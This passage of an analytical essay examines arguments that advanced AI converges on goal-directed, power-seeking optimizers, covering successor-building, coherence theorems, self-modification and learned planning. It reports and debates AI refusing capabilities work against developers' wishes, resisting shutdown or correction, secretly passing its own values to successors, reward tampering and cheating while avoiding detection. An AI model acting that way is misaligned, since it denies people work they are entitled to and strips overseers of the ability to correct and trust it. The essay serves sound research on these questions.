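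An AI could also build stronger successors in small steps. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* suggests that human-level AIs might first build a slightly more capable successor that they can still trust. A commenter on *AIs should also refuse to work on capabilities research* argued that an AI has an advantage over people building AI because it has its own program and the training process that produced it. That process has already made at least one mind with the AI's goals, so the commenter thought small changes to it might produce similar minds.

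Small risks add up, however. If each step has an independent 2% chance of changing the goals, the chance that the goals survive 30 steps is 0.98³⁰, or about 55%. The forest AI would refuse a single step with a 45% chance of changing its goals. But if each AI in the series considered only the next step, it would accept the 2% risk.

Testing each step doesn't completely solve this. Moser and colleagues show that a perfect checker becomes possible if it tests a limited number of candidates for a limited time and counts only what they do within that time. In their example of how this goes wrong, an AI can do ten tasks correctly, but too slowly for the test to count any of them. An update makes it fast at one task and unable to do another, so its test score rises from 0 to 1 while the number of tasks it can do falls from 10 to 9. After five such updates, all of which pass the test, the score is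 5 and the AI can do only five tasks. An occasional longer test would expose the loss, and *SAHOO* (2026) similarly proposes using several signals at once to monitor a self-improving system for drift.

### AIs that don't mind, and developers who insist

Some AIs might not object to a successor with different goals. A comment in the online discussion *truepath's shortform* suggests that an AI might not care much whether its later selves share its goals. An AI that only wants to finish its current job by Friday has no reason to care what a successor does next year. If its job is to design the best AI it can, it does that job by building the successor. Theorems about when agents preserve their goals rest on conditions that an AI of this kind may not meet.

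An AI might also want its successor to follow its developers' wishes instead of its own. A test question in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) puts a model in the role of designing its successor and asks it to choose between aligning the successor with an official specification and secretly giving it the model's own values. A model that sincerely chose the specification would still risk building a successor that ignored it, but its developers would share its goal and could help check the result.

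Manheim, in *AIs should also refuse to work on capabilities research*, argues that future AIs should refuse this work even when their developers want them to do it. He points out that companies usually discard a model once they have a better one, so an AI that helps with the research is working on its own replacement. But under the threshold formula, expecting to be replaced can also give an AI a reason to build a successor. An AI that expects its company to delete it soon, whatever it does, has a low N and so less to lose by gambling on a successor that might share some of its goals.

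Manheim admits that refusal may not achieve much, because companies can keep trying until they get a model that agrees, or punish refusals in training. Commenters disagreed about how well these tactics would work. One thought a model might learn to cooperate only in situations that looked like training. Another suggested that companies could use methods for controlling untrusted AI to stop models from secretly doing poor research. These replies suggest that the outcome depends more on whether developers can detect bad work than on what an AI wants.

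One participant in a role-playing exercise about future AI reported that the AIs, all of which had the wrong goals, refused to build superintelligences because they doubted they could control them. In another game, an AI stopped contributing to AI research until people it trusted took charge of the company. Because people were playing the AIs, this is evidence that people find Salib's reasoning natural when they imagine being an AI, but it is little evidence of what a trained model would do.

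### Races between AIs

Refusing is worth less if someone else will build a superintelligence anyway. Suppose the forest AI thinks refusing carries a 50% chance that a rival's AI will take over and leave it nothing, and that building its own successor would prevent this. Refusing is then worth only 30 million hectares, and the threshold rises from 40% to 70%.

Conitzer analyses a race in which two players each decide whether to start recursive self-improvement. He has companies or countries in mind, but the players could also be AIs. A player that starts gains 1, and each process that is started does expected damage r to both players. If the damage adds up, starting changes a player's own result by 1 − r, whatever the other does, so both players will start if r is below 1. Each then ends up with 1 − 2r. If r is above 1/2, this is worse for both than if neither had started, so the race is a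 prisoner's dilemma only when r is between 1/2 and 1. If r is above 1, even a player that cares only about itself does better by not starting.

Two players improving themselves might do no more damage than one. Perhaps self-improvement always leads to disaster or never does, and nobody knows which. If one player has already started, the other faces the same danger whether or not it joins in, so it may as well take the benefit. Conitzer compares this to two neighbours in a house that may be extremely flammable. If one of them is lighting candles anyway, the other might as well light some too. When r is above 1, each player would start if it expected the other to, but not otherwise. Both would therefore hold back if each could be sure that the other would, like companies that would pause if their rivals verifiably did.

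Salib thinks AIs might be better than people at agreeing not to build stronger successors. There may be only a few AIs capable of self-improvement at first, and they could prove their intentions by showing one another their code. But he notes that one AI might find it hard to understand another's code. This is close to the problem that made the AIs cautious, since an AI that could read a rival's goals well enough to trust it could probably check a successor's goals too. He also suggests that exact copies could predict one another's choices without reading any code. That would help copies of a single model agree, but rival companies train different models.

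## Does avoiding losses turn a self-modifying system into a utility maximizer?

The forest-restoring AI can work out when to refuse a successor because it can give every result a numerical score. Omohundro thought a self-improving AI would end up choosing as if it had such scores, whatever its starting design, because choosing any other way wastes resources. If he was right, step 3 of the convergence argument has a mathematical basis. Critics have since examined the mathematics closely, and it supports a narrower claim than his.

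### Four axioms and a pump

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's choices maximize expected utility exactly when its preferences between gambles meet four conditions, or axioms. A gamble here is any set of outcomes with a probability for each, and it can be a single certain outcome. The philosopher Elliott Thornley lists the axioms in *There are no coherence theorems*:

- Completeness: for any gambles X and Y, the agent prefers X, prefers Y, or is indifferent between them.
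- Transitivity: if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
- Independence: if it prefers X to Y, it also prefers a chance p of X (and otherwise Z) to the same chance of Y (and otherwise Z).
- Continuity: if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some mix of X and Z is better than Y, and some other mix is worse.

None of the axioms is about losses. Philosophers connect the two with a money pump, a series of trades that leaves an agent worse off by its own standards. Johan Gustafsson's book *Money-Pump Arguments* describes an agent that pays for something it could have kept for free, even though it knew in advance which choices it would face.

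Money pumps work well against circular preferences, like those of Omohundro's driver in the San Francisco Bay Area. The AI researcher Rohin Shah gives a short proof in a comment on Thornley's post. Suppose an agent would pay to move from situation 1 to situation 2, and pay again to move from 2 to 3. If it would then move from 3 back to 1 for free, it would end up where it started, with less money. So an agent that nobody can pump must refuse that last move unless someone pays it.

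Thornley accepts this proof but points out that it only rules out circular preferences. An agent can avoid these and still have no ranking between some of its options, which violates completeness. He argues that Omohundro wrongly took the absence of circular preferences to imply a full ranking. The gap also affects the other axioms, because Gustafsson's money pumps for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume complete preferences. Other theorems cited in this debate don't establish completeness either. Dutch book arguments, for example, show that an agent with inconsistent probabilities can accept bets that are sure to lose, but they concern its beliefs and don't constrain its preferences.

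A pump also needs someone to operate it. An AI with circular preferences among options that never come up loses nothing.

### Any behaviour fits some utility function

Even if an AI meets all four axioms, Shah argues, this alone doesn't tell us what it will do. Imagine a robot arm that opens and closes its gripper all day. If a utility function gives 1 to the history in which the arm does exactly this and 0 to every other history, the arm maximizes it perfectly. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* draws the general conclusion that any behaviour is consistent with coherence. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, use a similar construction. For any policy π, meaning a rule for choosing actions, they define

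u(history) = 1 if the latest action is the one π would choose, and 0 otherwise

and π is then optimal for u. Omohundro's driver could have a utility function that rewards driving in circles, in which case the fuel was well spent.

Shah suggests imagining a world without chance, where an AI never has to compare gambles. In that world, the theorem reduces to little more than a consistent ranking of outcomes. It would be very odd if we could deduce from such a ranking that the AI will take over the world.

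An obvious reply is to allow only utility functions that depend on the state of the world, such as the number of paperclips, and not on the path that led there. This rules out a special reward for driving in circles, but it adds an assumption about the AI's preferences. A function that gives every state the same value also still fits any behaviour.

Yudkowsky expects training to remove wasteful behaviour. If it does, that might supply the missing assumption, but this is a claim about training and isn't part of any coherence theorem. Shah thinks there are plausible arguments that AI will be goal-directed, and denies only that this follows from coherence.

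*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts Shah's logic but objects that his argument misses an important connection between coherence and goals. One possible connection is simplicity. A utility function for the robot arm has to list the arm's movements, so it is no shorter than a description of what the arm does. In contrast, the short description "Stockfish wants to win" helps predict how thousands of games will end. A utility function is informative when it is much simpler than the behaviour it explains, but the axioms don't require it to be simple.

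Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, makes the weaker claim that coherence pushes AI towards pursuing goals without guaranteeing that it will. This is plausible for an AI that already cares about some outcomes and has habits that interfere with them, since it has a reason to drop those habits. But the habits may survive if they control which changes the AI makes to itself.

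### Leaving some options unranked

Thornley objects that an agent can avoid sure losses without ranking all its options. For example, it might prefer a Fabergé egg to the same egg with a small scratch, but have no preference between a long-lost wedding album and either egg.

This differs from indifference. If the agent were indifferent between the egg and the album, scratching the egg would be enough to make it prefer the album. No utility function can describe its actual preferences, because the album would need the same number as both the intact egg and the scratched egg, while the intact egg needs a higher number than the scratched one.

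Someone could try to money-pump this agent with two trades. They first offer to swap its A for B, and it may agree because it has no preference between the two. They then offer A-minus in exchange for B, and it may agree again. The agent would then have a scratched egg when it could have kept a perfect one.

Thornley's solution is for the agent never to take an option that is worse than one it already turned down. After giving up A for the album, B, the agent refuses A-minus and keeps B. It can now end up with A or B, and it considers neither worse than the other. Refusing A-minus doesn't go against its preferences, because it never preferred A-minus to B.

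The rule never forces the agent to reject the better of two remaining options. It could do so only if the better one were worse than something the agent had already turned down. The other option would then be worse than that too, and an agent that saw this coming would not have made the earlier trade. The proof assumes that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, that it knows which trades are coming, and that it can predict its own later choices.

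Thornley hopes to use such gaps to build an AI that willingly shuts down when someone presses a button. An AI with no preference between running longer and shutting down sooner would have little reason to spend resources on protecting the button or pressing it. But if self-improving AI tends to fill in gaps in its preferences, it may remove this safety feature.

### Missed opportunities

In *Why Not Subagents?*, John Wentworth and David Lorell argue that avoiding losses would turn a self-modifying system into a utility maximizer. They describe two friends who share a pizza and change the topping only if both agree. John likes pepperoni best, then mushroom, then anchovy. David likes anchovy best, then pepperoni, then mushroom. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but they have no joint preference between anchovy and either of the others. John vetoes any change from mushroom to anchovy, and David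 vetoes any change from anchovy to pepperoni.

Suppose John and David expect 100 offers to swap a mushroom pizza for anchovy and 200 offers to swap an anchovy pizza for pepperoni. Their vetoes would block every swap. They could instead sign a contract in which John always accepts anchovy and David accepts pepperoni half the time, decided by a coin. On average, they would then swap 100 mushroom pizzas for anchovy and 100 anchovy pizzas for pepperoni. They would eat as much anchovy as before, but 100 of their mushroom pizzas would be replaced by pepperoni, which they both prefer to mushroom.

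A single AI that leaves options unranked is in a similar position, so Wentworth and Lorell conclude that it has reason to modify itself until its ranking is complete. This repairs Omohundro's argument, because the AI now changes to capture gains it would welcome but keeps missing, rather than to stop someone from draining its resources.

The argument is informal and has some acknowledged gaps. The friends think ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade, and they have to agree about which offers are likely. Contracts can also be expensive, and people who hide information from each other sometimes fail to reach a deal that would help them both.

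*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* replies with theorems showing that agents with incomplete preferences need not follow a plan that is strictly worse than another available plan. The friends do badly because they judge each trade separately. An agent that expected both offers could accept anchovy and then trade it for pepperoni, without changing its preferences. An agent that can't predict the offers will miss some opportunities, even if it has a utility function.

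Critics answer that this only moves the change to the beginning. An agent that chooses a plan for all its future trades has already settled how it will treat anchovy, and it may then behave as if it had ranked every option. It is still disputed whether a gap in its preferences is useful for safety if the gap exists only before the agent makes its plan.

Chance makes unranked options harder to handle. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two closed boxes contains the egg and which contains the album, and someone adds a dollar to the left box. Both boxes offer the same chances of an egg and an album, so *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* argues that a rational agent must prefer the one with the dollar. But however the coin landed, the agent doesn't consider the contents of the right box worse, because adding a dollar to the egg or the album doesn't make the agent prefer it to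 the other. A principle that forbids preferring one option to another that is never worse would therefore forbid preferring the left box. Doody argues in *Opaque Sweetening and Transitivity* that any plausible theory for such agents that follows this principle will violate transitivity, which Thornley's proof needs. An agent that wants to keep both its preferential gaps and its protection against money pumps should therefore prefer the box with the dollar.

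### How an agent values its future selves

Even if an AI acquires a utility function in the way Wentworth and Lorell suggest, it might not keep that function once it can rewrite itself. It might change its goal to something trivial and then be perfectly satisfied. Omohundro thought an AI would protect its current goal, and Everitt and colleagues worked out when this is true.

In their model, each action has two parts. The agent does something in the world and also chooses the policy or utility function it will have at the next step. It tries to maximize

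Σ γᵗ⁻¹ uₜ

where uₜ is its utility at step t, between 0 and 1, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later steps count for less. Their example is a chess-playing AI that finds a bug in its text interface. The bug lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1.

Suppose, for illustration, that the AI plays one game per step, γ is 0.9, and a win is worth 1. It currently wins half its games, so its expected total is 0.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 5. If it used the bug, it would stop trying and win one game in ten, for an expected total of 1.

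A *hedonistic* agent judges the future by whatever utility function it will have then. It uses the bug because it would then score 1 at every step, for a total of 10. Everitt and colleagues warn that the result might be an AI that cares only about surviving to enjoy its score, although it might not mind being switched off.

An *ignorant* agent judges the future by its current utility function but assumes that it will go on choosing as it does now. It expects a total of 5 whether or not it uses the bug, so it might use the bug by accident. Likewise, a Mars rover that didn't know its computer was part of the world might drive into a rock and damage the computer.

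A *realistic* agent also uses its current utility function but predicts what its changed self would do. It compares 5 with 1 and leaves the bug alone. Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every change it makes to itself leaves its choices just as good by its original utility function. Self-modification is therefore harmless in their model only when the agent foresees the effects of its changes and judges them by its current goals.

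Hibbard had proved a weaker result in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011). He showed that an agent that changes itself only if it expects a strict improvement never changes itself. Everitt and colleagues dropped that requirement and showed that the agent stays safe even when it breaks ties at random.

"Harmless" here means harmless to the goal the agent started with. If its developers gave it the wrong goal, a realistic agent will resist their attempts to correct it. If they designed it to learn their values gradually, it may rewrite itself to stop learning. The theorem also doesn't rule out the chess AI tampering with the chessboard program to make itself appear to win.

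The agent also has to be a perfect optimizer. Later work found that slightly imperfect self-modifying agents can get exponentially worse over time. If an agent discounts the future by a factor of γ per step and tolerates a loss of 0.01 in present value, it can tolerate a loss of 0.01/γᵗ that arrives t steps later. With γ at 0.9, the tolerated loss after 50 steps is nearly 2 out of a possible 10. Real AI systems are imperfect, so they may drift further from their goals than the theorem suggests.

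The theorem assumes that the agent has a utility function from the start, which is its main limit as support for the convergence argument. It can explain why a competent optimizer would remain one, but not how another kind of system would become one.

### Changing goals to get a better deal

Omohundro allowed some exceptions to goal preservation. For example, an agent might add a desire for revenge to its goals to deter attacks. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis*, develop such exceptions into a general case against fixed goals.

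They tell a story about a paperclip-making AI whose programmers discover that it has become about as intelligent as a person and consider switching it off. The AI could promise to look after them, but they would realize that it might break the promise once it no longer feared them. So it rewrites its utility function, in a way they can check, to give their wishes the same weight as paperclips.

Suppose that an AI which keeps its goal has a 10% chance of staying on, and would make 1,000 tonnes of paperclips if it did. Its expected output is 100 tonnes. If it changes its goal, it is sure to stay on but spends half its effort on the programmers, so it makes 500 tonnes. The AI should therefore change its goal, even when judged by the original one.

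Miller and colleagues argue that if others can see at least part of the AI's utility function and treat the AI differently because of it, the AI can't get the same result by only acting as if it had changed. This explains the apparent contradiction, and also why their case doesn't conflict with Everitt's theorem, which assumes that what the agent observes next does not depend on how it has modified itself. In the paperclip story, the programmers' reaction does depend on how the AI has modified itself.

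How much an AI would change its goals depends on its rivals. If it is far more powerful than they are, it has little reason to bargain and can keep its goals. If it has a few powerful rivals, it may change its goals somewhat. In extremely fierce competition, Miller and colleagues expect AIs to give up nearly all of their original goals and converge on almost the same utility function, one suited to surviving among other AIs.

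Each of these AIs still maximizes some utility function, so the case doesn't count against convergence on optimizers. But it makes their goals harder to predict from their developers' intentions. It also weakens Salib's argument a little, since an AI that expects to trade away part of its goal anyway has less to protect from a successor.

### Why different goals might lead to the same behaviour

Omohundro also expected AIs with very different goals to seek resources and avoid being switched off. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, prove a version of the claim about resources. Their universe consists of separate regions. An agent spends resources in each region and chooses the feasible plan that makes

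U = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

as large as possible, where sᵢ is the final state of region i and Uᵢ is how much the agent values it. The agent is indifferent to a region if Uᵢ is the same for every state.

An agent may have reason to use a region it doesn't care about. Suppose it can build solar panels in a desert, using 10 units of energy to collect 15. If it has the 10 units to spare, building the panels can't lower its total. If the 5 extra units would produce something it values elsewhere, leaving the desert alone is a mistake. Even an agent that cares about the desert may build the panels. It will do so if it values the untouched desert at 3 and the extra energy at 5.

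In this model, the agent trades with others only while trading gains it more than taking their resources would. Benson-Tilsen and Soares admit that the theorems are not mathematically difficult and that they apply to reality only as far as the simple model does. In the model, the agent always finds the best possible plan, and extra resources never harm it. In reality, extra resources can bring new burdens, as when a company that doubles its warehouses also has to hire guards.

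Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021) instead count how many possible goals would favour a given choice. Suppose an AI can shut down, which leads to one final state, or stay on and choose among three others. There are 24 ways to assign four different rewards to these four states, and shutdown gets the highest reward in only 6. In the other 18, an AI that maximizes reward stays on. The actual theorems cover more complicated situations, but they rely on the same idea that most reward functions favour keeping options open.

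In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) objects that developers don't pick a reward function at random. If they give the highest reward to shutting down when asked, they get one of the other six arrangements. The counting shows that developers need to choose carefully, which is much weaker than showing that they will fail. Thorstad also points out that keeping options open and avoiding shutdown differ from seeking power over people, and that some of the modelled dangers have simple technical fixes.

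*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) argues that none of the leading defences of instrumental convergence establishes a strong enough thesis to support fears of human disempowerment. Power might be useful for many goals without many agents pursuing it, because agents usually care about more than one thing. Thorstad writes that he has many uses for money but wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it. Even agents that seek power might seek only a modest amount. To support the fears, someone would have to show that a wide range of agents would seek enough power to permanently end human control if they succeeded.

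The usual argument for this stronger claim is that developers will give AI the wrong goals by mistake. Thorstad accepts that small mistakes are likely but doubts that they would grow so large. He told GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

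That answer shows that a language model can understand what people want from an instruction. It is weaker evidence about how an agent would behave on a hard job with few restrictions. The agents Bengio described cheated on their tasks while trying to avoid detection, which suggests that at least some of them could tell their developers would object. Thorstad has a stronger argument about the theorems, since they don't determine how much weight a real AI would give to people.

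In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin disputes a different part of the argument, the claim that an AI has reason to gather extreme amounts of resources because doing so "promotes" its goals. Sharadin considers two philosophical accounts of what promoting a goal means, one based on probability and the other on fit, and argues that neither supports this claim. The objection applies to arguments about what an AI has *reason* to do. Benson-Tilsen and Soares avoid it by calculating which plan is best, but their result then applies only to an AI that actually chooses the best plan.

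### The part of Omohundro's claim that survives

Omohundro's claim is most plausible as a prediction about AI that already has goals for the world. If such an AI can foresee the effects of changing itself, it has good reason to remove habits that waste what it values. It also has reason to keep its goals, unless other agents will reward it for changing them, and to collect useful resources when it can do so without sacrificing anything it values. It might still leave some options unranked if it plans carefully.

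Omohundro's argument supports step 3 only if something else makes the AI care about results, such as training that rewards them or developers who deliberately build goals in. Self-improvement could then turn an AI that pursues its goals clumsily into one that pursues them very well.

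## Does a search for capable systems find systems that plan?

Step 4 of the convergence argument is the claim that a search for more capable AI will find goal-directed optimizers rather than systems that just have a large stock of good habits. Training that rewards results could make an AI care about those results, but it could also produce only the habits. A thermostat keeps a room warm without comparing plans, and a network might do well at thousands of tasks by having a similarly simple mechanism for each.

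### What the search would have to be like

A capability search would end in strong optimizers only if four things were true:

1. The designs it can try include strong optimizers.
2. A path leads to them on which nearly every step raises the score.
3. The score rewards what strong optimizers are good at.
4. The search looks far enough around to get past designs that are merely better than their neighbours.

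In *An Exploratory Toy AI Takeoff Model*, niplav simulates a program that looks for better versions of itself in an artificial landscape. Each point stands for an algorithm, and its height is that algorithm's ability to search. The program starts at a random point. In each round it moves to a higher neighbouring point if there is one, then checks every point in a box around itself and moves to the highest. A more able program gets a bigger box. Its ability also grows by 0.1% each round to represent outside improvements, such as faster computers.

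niplav ran the program once on each of 14 landscapes, for 2,048 rounds. In nine runs its ability jumped at least once after the first round, and in the other five it didn't. On one three-dimensional landscape, the program climbed from a height of 11 to 246 by the fourth round and then stopped, probably because it had reached a local peak, a point higher than everything near it. On a four-dimensional landscape, a late jump made the program about 16 times more able at once. Until then it had found nothing much better within its box, and only the slow outside growth had widened the box enough to reach higher ground.

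These results depend heavily on the landscape. niplav generated it with a method for drawing realistic mountains, which gives neighbouring points similar heights, so climbing uphill works well. Real algorithms probably differ far more, with a few very good ones among a huge number that do nothing useful. Climbing uphill works badly when the high points are that isolated.

The model also assumes two of the four conditions: that strong searchers exist somewhere in the landscape, and that height measures exactly the ability that helps with the next search. A company that selects AI models for writing polite emails may not be selecting for that ability. Each point in the landscape has only a height, so the model doesn't show whether the best algorithms plan.

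### Why varied tasks favour a planner

Hubinger and colleagues give a reason to think that a search for capable systems finds systems that plan, at least when tasks vary a lot. Suppose a robot has to cross a building by making ten choices in a row, with eight options each time. There are 8¹⁰ possible sequences, or about 1.07 billion. If the building never changes, the robot needs to remember only one of them. If someone rearranges the doors every day, a robot that relies on stored sequences instead of planning needs one for every arrangement it might meet. A small network can't store that many, and ten million practice runs would cover less than 1% of the possible sequences.

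A planner needs only a general procedure for looking at today's doors and working out a route. If it can tell after each choice whether it is still on the right route, it has to check at most 80 options. Otherwise it might have to try all 1.07 billion routes, so a good planner also needs to judge well which routes look promising.

Hubinger and colleagues express the trade-off in a formula. Training can do a limited amount of selecting, P, measured in bits, where each bit halves the set of possible behaviours. The network will face N situations that each need a completely different behaviour. Training can spend f(x) bits on building a planner that does x bits of selecting each time it runs, and divide the rest among the N situations. The total for each situation is then

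(P − f(x)) / N + x

The x isn't divided by N because a planner can apply all of its effort to whatever situation it is in. Suppose P is 1,000 bits and a 20-bit planner uses 800 of them, leaving 200 for stored responses. With 10 situations, a system with only stored responses gets 100 bits in each, while one with the planner gets 20 + 20 = 40. With 100 situations, the first gets 10 bits in each and the second gets 2 + 20 = 22.

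This is a toy model, as Hubinger and colleagues stress. Its most doubtful assumption is that the situations have nothing in common. In a real building, a rule like "follow the exit signs" would work for many arrangements of the doors, so stored rules can handle more situations than the formula implies.

Training may also favour planners because it tends to find simple networks, and a procedure for solving mazes can be shorter than a list of every turn in one long maze. Another possible reason is that people plan, so a network that learns to predict what people do may have to learn something about planning, which it could then use to choose its own actions. This applies particularly to language models, because they learn from text that people wrote.

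### When stored rules win

Simple rules are enough for perfect play at tic-tac-toe, so training on it need not produce a planner. Restricting an AI to one narrow job has a similar effect, because it reduces the variety of tasks the AI must handle. Hubinger and colleagues therefore suggest that building many separate services, as Drexler proposes, might make learned optimizers less likely.

Planning also takes time whenever the system runs, whereas a system can learn a rule once during training and store it. Stored rules therefore have an advantage if developers penalize slow answers or have far more computing power for training than for use.

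Even when a planner would do best, training may not produce one. Most training methods change a network in small steps and keep going in whatever direction improves the score, and half a planner may not improve it. For example, a network that can predict the results of its moves but can't compare them gains nothing from the predictions, so training might never add the ability to compare.

In at least one case, training can get there. Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, studied transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. They proved that a transformer with two layers can learn depth-first search, which follows one route until it hits a dead end, then backs up and tries another. The trained network also works on maps it has never seen. They showed that a transformer with k layers, where k is at least 3, can look ahead

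1 + 2ᵏ⁻³

steps, which is 2 steps for three layers and 129 for ten. But the proof that training finds the method covers only two layers, and it assumes carefully chosen training examples.

A search for capable systems can go beyond what training can reach, because people or AI can also write a planner by hand. The strongest programs for chess and Go combined a trained network with a search procedure that programmers had written. The network may have less planning to learn in such a system, but the system as a whole still plans.

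### Networks that plan in games

When Hubinger and colleagues wrote in 2019, nobody had a clear example of a network that had learned to plan its actions without a built-in planner. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Bush, Chung and colleagues found one that plays Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes around a grid onto targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so one careless push can make a puzzle impossible to solve. The network had learned from 250 million moves of practice, without being given a model of the game.

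Bush and colleagues trained linear probes, which are simple models, to predict from the network's internal activity where it would later push each box. The predictions formed routes from boxes to targets when drawn on the board. The network extended these routes from both ends at once and replaced some that turned out to be blocked. Its plans improved when the researchers made it stand still for five moves before starting.

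A probe can detect activity that has no effect on behaviour, so the researchers also altered the activity. They made 200 puzzles in which the player could take a short or a long route, and changed the network's activity so that it represented the long route as the plan. The player then took the long route 90% to 99% of the time, depending on which of the network's three layers they changed. With random changes of similar size, it did so about 30% of the time. Attempts to redirect a box succeeded 56% to 81% of the time.

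*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains much of the mechanism in a similar network. The network stores its planned routes in 59 "path channels". Erasing what these channels had stored from earlier moves reduced the share of puzzles it solved by 57.6%, while doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. Certain connections extend a route one square at a time and also cut it back when it runs into a wall. The network had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, but strengthening these connections by a factor of 1.4 enabled it to solve a 40-by-40 board.

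Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that learned optimizers that act as agents exist. They also found a small difference between the objective the network had learned and the reward it was trained on. Training deducted 0.1 points for every move, but the network's planned routes contain no record of their length. The network usually takes the shorter of two routes only because it finishes planning the shorter one sooner. This difference is harmless, but it is the kind that Hubinger and colleagues predicted.

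Sokoban is close to an ideal case for learned planning. The boards keep changing, mistakes can be permanent, and this type of network can run several rounds of computation before each move. Success in Sokoban shows that training can find planners under favourable conditions, but not that it usually does.

A network can also contain a planner without acting on its results. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) studied the network inside Leela Chess Zero, a very strong chess engine, without the engine's separate search program. Earlier researchers had shown that this network represents future moves. Sandmann and colleagues worked out which move it would choose after each of its 15 layers. In 8,648 puzzles, the network favored the right move at an intermediate layer but a different move by the end, even though its look-ahead was working normally.

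The right move was usually a sacrifice, but the network usually played a quiet move instead. When the researchers shifted its activity away from safe play, it solved 71.7% of these puzzles. Playing safe is sensible in most chess positions, and training had made the habit strong enough to override a correct calculation. A search may therefore find systems that plan but don't consistently act on their plans.

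### Planning in language models

*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) points out that the planning in these games is specific to one task and looks a limited distance ahead. Language models handle far more varied tasks, so the argument from variety suggests they should plan too. But they write one word or piece of a word at a time, and it is hard to tell from the text whether they planned the ending in advance.

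Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied the internal activity of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku as it wrote rhyming couplets. After a line about someone who saw a carrot and had to grab it, the model wrote a line ending in "rabbit". Its internal activity represented that word before the model began that line. When the researchers altered this activity, the model changed both the last word and the words leading up to it.

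Smaller models seem to plan much less. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) had Qwen-3 models finish sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". To write "an accountant", a model has to choose "an" before it gets to the noun. The model with 14 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network, got "an" right more than 80% of the time, while the two smallest always wrote "a". Switching off the activity that represented the noun made the models worse at choosing "an", so they were using that activity to make the choice.

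In rhyming couplets, however, even the 14-billion-parameter model mostly started the second line without planning its ending. Near the end of that line, it retrieved the rhyme sound from the first line. Hanna and Ameisen could often make the larger models end on a different rhyme, but the words before the rhyme didn't lead up to it any better.

*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) tested three families of models with up to 70 billion parameters. In the largest model of each family, a probe could predict the coming rhyme from the activity at the line break. Ma and Rui then replaced that activity with activity from a poem that had a different rhyme. Gemma-3-27B switched to the new rhyme up to 63% of the time, while the other models hardly ever did. All three families had the information, but only Gemma-3-27B, which was not the largest model tested, was using it at that point.

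Hanna and Ameisen suggest that reinforcement learning may create more pressure to plan, because the model has to continue from its own mistakes. In ordinary pretraining, a model that picks the wrong word gets the correct one before it predicts the next.

*Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (Nagar and Tan, 2026) gives some evidence that small models can become more capable without learning to plan. Nagar and Tan used reinforcement learning to teach three language models tic-tac-toe. Training raised the share of turns on which the models picked the best move from at most 8% to between 27% and 76%. Inside the best model, it mainly strengthened the use of facts already in the prompt, such as how far the game had gone. Strategic ideas, such as a fork that threatens to win in two ways, remained weakly represented. When the researchers rotated or mirrored a board, the models chose the matching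 move little more than half the time. But tic-tac-toe doesn't require planning, so the result is weak evidence about what the same training does on harder tasks.

All these experiments concern planning that a model does without writing it out. Reasoning models can also write a plan, check it and revise it, so a model that can't plan a line of verse internally may still be able to plan a day's programming in writing. Written reasoning also lets a model save and recall information, which Hubinger and colleagues expected to favour learned optimizers because it gives a network more room to calculate. Taufeeque and colleagues nevertheless consider it unresolved whether modern AI agents optimize for a goal internally or only appear to.

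### Plans that end with the task

The Sokoban network plans for the board in front of it. It prefers boxes to be on targets on every board, but nothing in these experiments suggests that it would do worse on one board to do better on the next. A goal that persisted across tasks could lead to such sacrifices. For example, a delivery agent with such a goal might deliver today's parcels late because it spent the morning getting control of more vans.

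If training scores each task separately, it won't reward these sacrifices, and it will discourage them when they lower the score. This is a good reason to expect planners whose aims end with the task, which would be much closer to Drexler's services than to MIRI's superintelligence.

The reason gets weaker as tasks get longer. An agent whose only task is running a research programme for a year could have grounds to gather computers and protect its budget, even if it cared about nothing beyond that task. Training might also produce one general aim, such as getting high marks, because it takes less space than a separate aim for every kind of task. Hubinger and colleagues' point about compactness would then apply to aims as well as plans. The studies of Sokoban, chess and verse can't settle this, because none of them let a network trade off one task against another.

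### Whether training makes an AI want reward

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alexander Turner argued against the idea that a sufficiently capable reinforcement learning agent would want reward above everything else. That idea may seem to follow from textbooks, which often describe reinforcement learning as learning to act so as to get the most reward.

Turner argues that reward changes the network during training, and that the network need not represent reward as a goal. Suppose developers reward a robot for fetching the post. Each reward strengthens whatever calculations led to it. The robot may come to value having the post, or it may acquire a habit of walking to the front door at nine. Turner would call it a reward optimizer only if it reliably chose the reward when it could have either the reward or the post, but not both.

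In 2023 Turner added a note limiting the essay to methods that don't plan with a model of the world. Some readers replied that this leaves out the agents that matter most. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi, searches for moves with high predicted value. These readers expect more capable agents to search in a similar way for actions with high predicted reward.

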